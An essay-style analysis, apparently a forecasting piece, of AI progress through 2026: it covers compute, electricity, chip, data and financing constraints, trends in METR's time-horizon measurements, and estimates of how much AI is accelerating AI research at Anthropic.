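OpenAI stopped scaling up training compute for a while. Its very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in early 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI concentrating on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. Models kept improving anyway, so progress can continue even when the largest training runs stop growing.

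Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expects the 2030 target to be reached about a year late. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest training run will use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. These estimates imply nearly fourfold growth a year until 2028 and only about 2.2-fold growth a year afterwards.

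### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study was too cautious about power. It projected that AI data centers in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, ten times the level of 2023. (One gigawatt supplies roughly a million American homes.) In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the world will add about 30 gigawatts in 2026. If half of that is in the United States, the share Epoch AI has assumed in its projections, the country is adding about 15 gigawatts in one year, half of what the study expected it to have by 2030.

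A single training run will not strain the US electricity supply. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimate that the largest runs in 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, at most about 1.3% of US generating capacity in 2024. The difficulty is getting that much power to a few places quickly. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit now to the sites they want in 2028.

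Growth slows even in optimistic plans. Dylan Patel expects another 50 gigawatts in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, so annual additions rise by two-thirds in the first year and two-fifths in the second. New chips partly offset this slowdown. He estimates that they do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortages in 2025 were in memory and in packaging, the step that joins chips to their memory.

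Demand for AI chips has grown faster than supply. The price of renting them had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) found that it had risen 30% in four months. AI companies also have to divide their computing power between serving customers and doing research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two.

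Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel disagree about whether high prices can fix the shortage. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that $6 billion spent on a chip factory yields a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt earns about $100 billion a year. He argues that somebody will pay for more factories at those returns. Dylan Patel agrees about the returns but thinks the money will arrive slowly. Advanced factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, which depends on mirrors from Carl Zeiss. He expects ASML to make only about 100 of its most advanced machines in 2030. Suppliers so far down the supply chain have been slow to believe how much demand is coming. Dylan Patel is probably right about this decade, because even a supplier that changed its mind today would need years to expand.

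Training compute has also grown because developers have made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. This source of growth is nearly used up. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because better methods appear while they are still going. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length by around 2027, after which developers will need more chips to keep up the same growth.

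### Data

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and expected it to grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable total. But many newer models use only a small part of their network for each word, which saves computation but requires much more text.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay by Nesov, estimates that a model of this kind on the scale possible in 2026 should ideally learn from 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Repeating the same text up to five times does little harm, but that yields only 200 trillion, half the ideal. Nesov expects the largest model of 2028 to have 4.5 times too little data, and the largest of 2031 about 15 times too little.

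Reinforcement learning has made the data limit less serious. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers train the next model on the successful attempts. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely removes the limit. In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that such training mostly brought out abilities a model already had. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so this looks wrong for mathematics, though it may still be true where nobody can check an answer quickly. Either way, reinforcement learning has gone from a tiny share of training compute in 2024 to the majority now, so it can no longer grow much faster than training compute as a whole.

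### Money

Leading developers have increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

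To keep up fourfold growth from then on, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year. Even doubling each year from about $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, between 7% and 8% of today's world output. The largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on these chips and data centers, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that their investment would reach nearly $700 billion this year.

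*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date by tracking the cost of a system for training one leading model. Such a system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same rate, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the author considers borderline, and $770 billion in 2030, which would require AI to be a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take until about 2050.

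That essay predates the boom in AI revenue, and lenders have since been willing to finance large AI projects. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. About $34.5 billion was for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases, and the rest was for five data centers. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and Google partly guarantees the rent on the data centers. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed chip debt and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power.

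Market conditions worsened in the autumn. Reuters reported in November, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread more easily. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026).

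Anthropic's borrowing is circular in this sense. Google and Broadcom earn more when Anthropic installs more chips, and they also promise to cover lenders' losses if the payments stop. If demand for AI collapsed, both companies would lose sales just as lenders called on their guarantees. Epoch AI's case shows that investors will lend on these terms in a boom, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so in a slump.

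Tighter credit would still have little effect on computing power in 2027. Lenders have already committed the money for Anthropic's chips and expect to pay out about $24 billion of it by summer 2027. Builders have also started on most of the large sites due to open that year. Expensive credit would mainly reduce the capacity that opens from 2028 onwards, when growth was likely to slow anyway. The autumn's events make that slowdown more likely and perhaps somewhat earlier, but falling share prices alone do not show that it has begun.

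### Why the yearly chance peaks before growth slows

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made an influential early forecast of when AI could transform the economy. Cotra used biological brains to estimate how much computation training such AI might take. One estimate was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was the computation performed by all the brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make each amount affordable, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

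Forecasts like this are very sensitive to growth rates. A later model assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* replaced that figure with the measured one, a factor of 12. This and one other change moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030.

A simplified version shows why so much of the probability falls before the slowdown. Suppose superintelligence needs more effective compute than anyone has today, and the required amount is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next eight factors of ten. The chance of reaching it in a given year is that year's growth, in factors of ten, divided by eight. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year for four years, slightly less than the twelvefold estimate, and that growth then slows to a quarter of a factor of ten a year.

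| Years from now | Growth per year | Chance added each year | Total chance by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 factor of ten | 12.5% | 50% |
| 5–8 | ¼ factor | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| 9–20 | ¼ factor | 3.1% | 100% |

Half of the probability falls in the first four years and the other half in the next sixteen. Someone who accepts these numbers and sees no superintelligence after four years should think it less likely to arrive in the fifth year than it was in the fourth. Given that it had not arrived earlier, the chance was 20% in the fourth year (12.5 out of the remaining 62.5 percentage points) and is only about 6% in the fifth (3.1 out of 50).

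The drop to a quarter of a factor of ten a year is probably too steep. If spending on training stopped rising, cheaper chips would still add 0.17 factors of ten a year and threefold software progress would add 0.48, for a total of 0.65 and a chance of about 8% a year. The total would fall to a quarter only if software progress slowed from threefold to about 1.2-fold a year. In a discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader guessed that if companies froze both computing power and hiring, software progress would take two or three years to halve. With software at half speed, the chance is about 5% a year. So the yearly chance probably falls by a third to a half, or somewhat more, rather than by three-quarters. It might not fall at all if AI took over enough of the research to speed up software while compute slowed.

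The 50% comes entirely from the assumption about how much compute is needed. If the requirement could lie anywhere in the next sixteen factors of ten, the chance within four years would be 25%. If it lay between five and eight factors of ten away, the chance would be zero until after the slowdown, and the yearly chance would peak later. Some researchers doubt that any amount of compute would be enough with current methods. Epoch AI can measure how fast the inputs grow, but nobody can infer from those measurements how much is enough.

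## What do measured trends in AI ability imply?

Forecasters can measure what AI models can do, rather than the inputs to AI, and extend that trend. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can do, based on how long they take people. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months recently. If either rate continues, AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a working year sometime between autumn 2027 and mid-2031. Whether such an AI could take over research is much less clear, because most research is harder to specify and check than METR's tasks.

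### How METR measures a time horizon

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes people, not how long it takes the AI. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the easiest, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples, takes about an hour. Getting a program for testing financial trades to run thirty times faster takes eight hours. A computer can grade every task.

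The researchers then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on the same tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks without human times, they estimated the length themselves.

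Next, each AI attempted each task about eight times. AIs succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

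A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

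GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over this period (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still between six and seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the change of tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time by about a fifth.

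METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, called the new version already nearly saturated. In March METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

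METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

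### Extending the trend

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. That is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, or about seven doublings, since 2⁷ is 128. Seven doublings take two years, ending in early 2028, if each takes 105 days (three and a half months), or just over four years, ending in spring 2030, if each takes seven months.

The starting point is uncertain too, so the table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's interval and for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that horizon as about four hours.

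| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 7.0 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 7.9 | June 2028 | October 2030 |
| 55 hours (high end) | 5.2 | September 2027 | March 2029 |
| 4 hours (80% success) | 9.0 | October 2028 | June 2031 |

The projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. METR's interval covers more than a sixfold range of horizons, but at the fast rate, moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the date by only nine months. Changing from the fast rate to the slow one shifts it by one and a half to nearly three years.

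In a similar calculation in 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 more doublings. Even if each doubling takes seven months, AI would reach 167 hours by March 2028, just before the earliest date they gave.

### Indices that combine many tests

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so forecasters also use indices that combine many benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The best known is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. No model is run on every test, but enough models are run on the same tests for a statistical method called item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and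 validity of AI time horizons* that combining so many tests leaves the index's units with no meaning outside the index.

The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), gives two growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. (Anthropic's version has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.)

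Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, and at 16.4 points, every 111 days. These figures support the fast rate less than they seem to, because the rule comes from the same models that METR had tested. They mainly suggest that newer models have not fallen behind the trend.

Gregory Lewis's more basic objection, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, is that a higher score shows that one model is better than another but not by how much, because one step on a benchmark may be a large gain in ability and the next a trivial one. If so, nobody can tell from an index alone whether progress is speeding up. The main advantage of METR's measure is that its unit, human working hours, at least means something outside the test.

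### What the trends of 2025 missed

In August 2025 many people thought progress was steady but unspectacular. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by then. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

The following January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. The best model measured by then had a horizon of about five hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was already much too low. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate alone was weak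 evidence of a jump, but the next model soon had an even higher estimate.

AI models have improved quickly on visual puzzles, which had looked like a lasting weakness. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* noted that models failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people can often solve in minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on it. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

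The results in mathematics are even harder to fit to a trend. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI also helped settle a problem that had stood for 87 years.

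Nobody can place these proofs on METR's scale, because no person has ever finished the task, so there is no human completion time to use. They do show that a 50% horizon of a few days is not an upper limit on what AI can achieve. But mathematics is unusually favorable to AI, because a computer can check a proof and a single success matters even if many attempts failed.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

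METR's tasks come with clear instructions and involve no other people. Real jobs depend on knowledge of past decisions and on colleagues, and often nobody can define success precisely. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark therefore shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR's human testers were a small and biased sample.

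Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, the tasks' average messiness score was only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons.

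Data from inside AI companies now offer a better test. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has enough detail for a rough version of METR's own calculation. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of those ranges gives these horizons:

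| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's fast and slow rates. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The 80% figures come from extending the curve well below the task lengths in the data, but they agree with Naam's figure. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they gave agents harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

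Part of the gap between these horizons and METR's comes from whose working time is measured. When METR tried some of its own programming work as a test, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. OpenAI's estimates are probably for a researcher who knows the project. If so, 2 hours 13 minutes would be 11 to 40 hours for a contractor, which is in line with METR's results. The same adjustment turns 16 minutes into at most about five hours, still well short of the nearly nine hours METR's trend implies.

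The trend does not seem to result from using tidy tasks, but these tasks make AI look more reliable than it is. If the length of OpenAI's research tasks that AI can complete with 50% success keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working year in late 2030. Progress at 80% success has been too slow to project a useful date.

AI lags most in judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

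### How much can so few long tasks show?

METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that are eight hours or longer, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AIs than a two-minute one, so progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

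GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of the growth after 2023 came from crossing this easy stretch. But the fast rate continued beyond it. In version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take people probably doesn't change the trend much either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the timings could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would move the dates in the first table by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more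 skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could bias the doubling time.

### What horizon would be enough?

A working year, the figure Kokotajlo also uses, is only a guess at how long a task AI must be able to complete to automate AI development. Gary Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, and that 50% success is a low bar for any such project.

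Because the growth is exponential, raising the required task length delays automation relatively little. If automation required AI to complete tasks of ten working years instead of one, it would take another 3.3 doublings, or just under a year at the fast rate and just under two at the slow one.

Reliability is the harder problem. A 50% success rate is useful when answers are easy to check and failure does little harm, as with much software, but not when mistakes do serious damage or go unnoticed for months. Running the AI again helps only with tasks that it sometimes completes. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited attempts and perfect checking would have raised its success rate there only to about two-thirds. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But measuring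 a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and in OpenAI's figures for real work, the 50% and 80% horizons appear to be moving apart.

### Will the trend bend?

*METR Time Horizons* gives a good reason to expect slower growth. Horizons grew unusually fast from 2024, when developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and that spending cannot keep growing as fast. The essay, written after version 1.1 appeared, predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed no sign of this in the first months of 2026, but the intervals around their estimated horizons are too wide to rule it out. The slowdown in computing power expected around 2028 would also come before horizons on the slow trend reached a working year.

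Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research. There is a mathematical reason to expect faster growth eventually. An AI that could match people on projects of any length would have an unlimited horizon, which a trend with a fixed doubling time never reaches. METR found that a fixed doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that accelerates in this way, so any such acceleration must have come later.

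Even a small, steady change in the doubling time has a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes 105 days, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. A 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would then reach a working year after seven doublings, or about 550 days, in September 2027. That is six months earlier than if every doubling took 105 days. The horizon would become unlimited after 1,050 days, in early 2029. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the horizon would reach a working year in December 2028.

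## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI has very probably begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic. In November METR estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. But METR could not publish most of its evidence. Other estimates of how much AI helps range from less than twofold to twelvefold, partly because they measure different things.

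### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the team asked whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR published its answers on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

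Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written and records of spending on AI agents. The team also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as acknowledging that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

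The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that without the unreleased models, one could still say that Claude Mythos brought a single jump in the spring and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

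METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

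People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them, although there are signs that AI working alone will soon contribute more.

### A person's speed and a company's pace

The most striking number in METR's assessment came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company is only twice as fast, which may seem odd if those reports are accurate.

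Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A task can become much faster without the person's whole job speeding up as much, because some of the work stays slow. Suppose AI makes 70% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other 30% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 30 + 7 = 37 hours, so the speed-up is

1 / (0.30 + 0.70/10) = 1 / 0.37 ≈ 2.7

Even if AI did the 70% instantly, the researcher would be only 3.3 times as fast.

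The company's rate of progress rises by less again, because research needs experiments as well as people, and experiments use computing power. Greenblatt has suggested a rough rule for combining the two:

pace of progress = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

where each quantity is a multiple of its earlier level. If researchers produce 2.7 times as much with the same computing power, progress becomes 2.7^0.55, or about 1.7 times as fast. The same company could therefore truthfully report tasks done ten times faster, researchers who achieve 2.7 times as much, and progress at 1.7 times the old pace.

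The exponents are only an informed guess, but the rule is a useful check on the Slack polls. A twelvefold rise in every researcher's output would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, which is above even the high figure that METR said would not surprise it. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into the same gain for the company. The employees probably also overestimated their own gains.

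### Why self-reports mislead

People have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed before. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and it randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. METR found that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. On a small set of similar tasks, an AI agent working alone often wrote code that passed every automated test, but its code very rarely passed human review.

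The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because it tested the tools of early 2025 on people who were partly still learning to use them. It is still a good reason to be cautious about surveys, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. METR has found it hard to run such a trial again, since many developers no longer want to work without AI.

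The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. Finishing a minor chore in a tenth of the time adds little value if the chore was barely worth doing. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

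Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In November 2025, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a LessWrong post by the user wunan, suspected that these figures were inflated. By March 2026 the median had risen to fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a precise meaning for that claim. If it is true, Anthropic should be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

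METR had also criticised Anthropic for using a staff survey to support the opposite conclusion. The company's February 2026 Risk Report used the survey to help argue that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence, including its own tests.

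### What merged code suggests

Measuring output avoids relying on people's own sense of how productive they are. In the second quarter of 2026, code contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR, the first author of its paper on time horizons, tried in July to work out what the eightfold increase says about research. Let *β* be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *M* the factor by which their code output has grown. In a standard economic model of work that needs two inputs, and assuming that AI helps with nothing but code, their total output grows by

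*U* = *M*^*β*

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, *U* is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Kwa shows that the estimated overall gain depends little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time to the other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. The time they save brings their overall gain to 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all day coding, so AI need only have made coding about four times faster, and the overall gain is 3.1-fold. The two results are close partly by luck, because the formula is least sensitive to this assumption when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is near the actual figure.

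Counting lines of code is a more serious problem. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task, and correcting for the middle of that range leaves a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's colleagues also build things with AI that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that draws a diagram of a project's remaining tasks.

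On the other hand, the first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The table uses Greenblatt's rule to convert these gains into a pace of progress, assuming computing power stays the same.

| Basis | Researchers' output | Company's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code, corrected for wordiness | about 2 times | 1.5 times |
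| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Gain needed to double the pace | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times |

Kwa's estimate therefore does not contradict Anthropic, which said in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it is tempting to say that AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues instead get 1.7. Their figure matches what one gets by treating the causes as multiplying each other:

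2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

The two factors multiply to 2, as they should, whereas 1.8 from AI and 1.2 from everything else would give 2.16. The choice of method makes little difference, because both methods give about 1.7 for AI when applied to the measured 1.9. METR's uncertainty about the total matters much more. Applying the same 80% to its figures of 1.3 and 3 gives an AI speedup between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

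Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, progress that fast requires researchers to produce about 2.6 times as much. That is close to Kwa's figure of 2.5, though his is for the spring and METR's is for October. The agreement is encouraging because one estimate is based on code and the other on test scores, but it depends on exponents that nobody has measured well.

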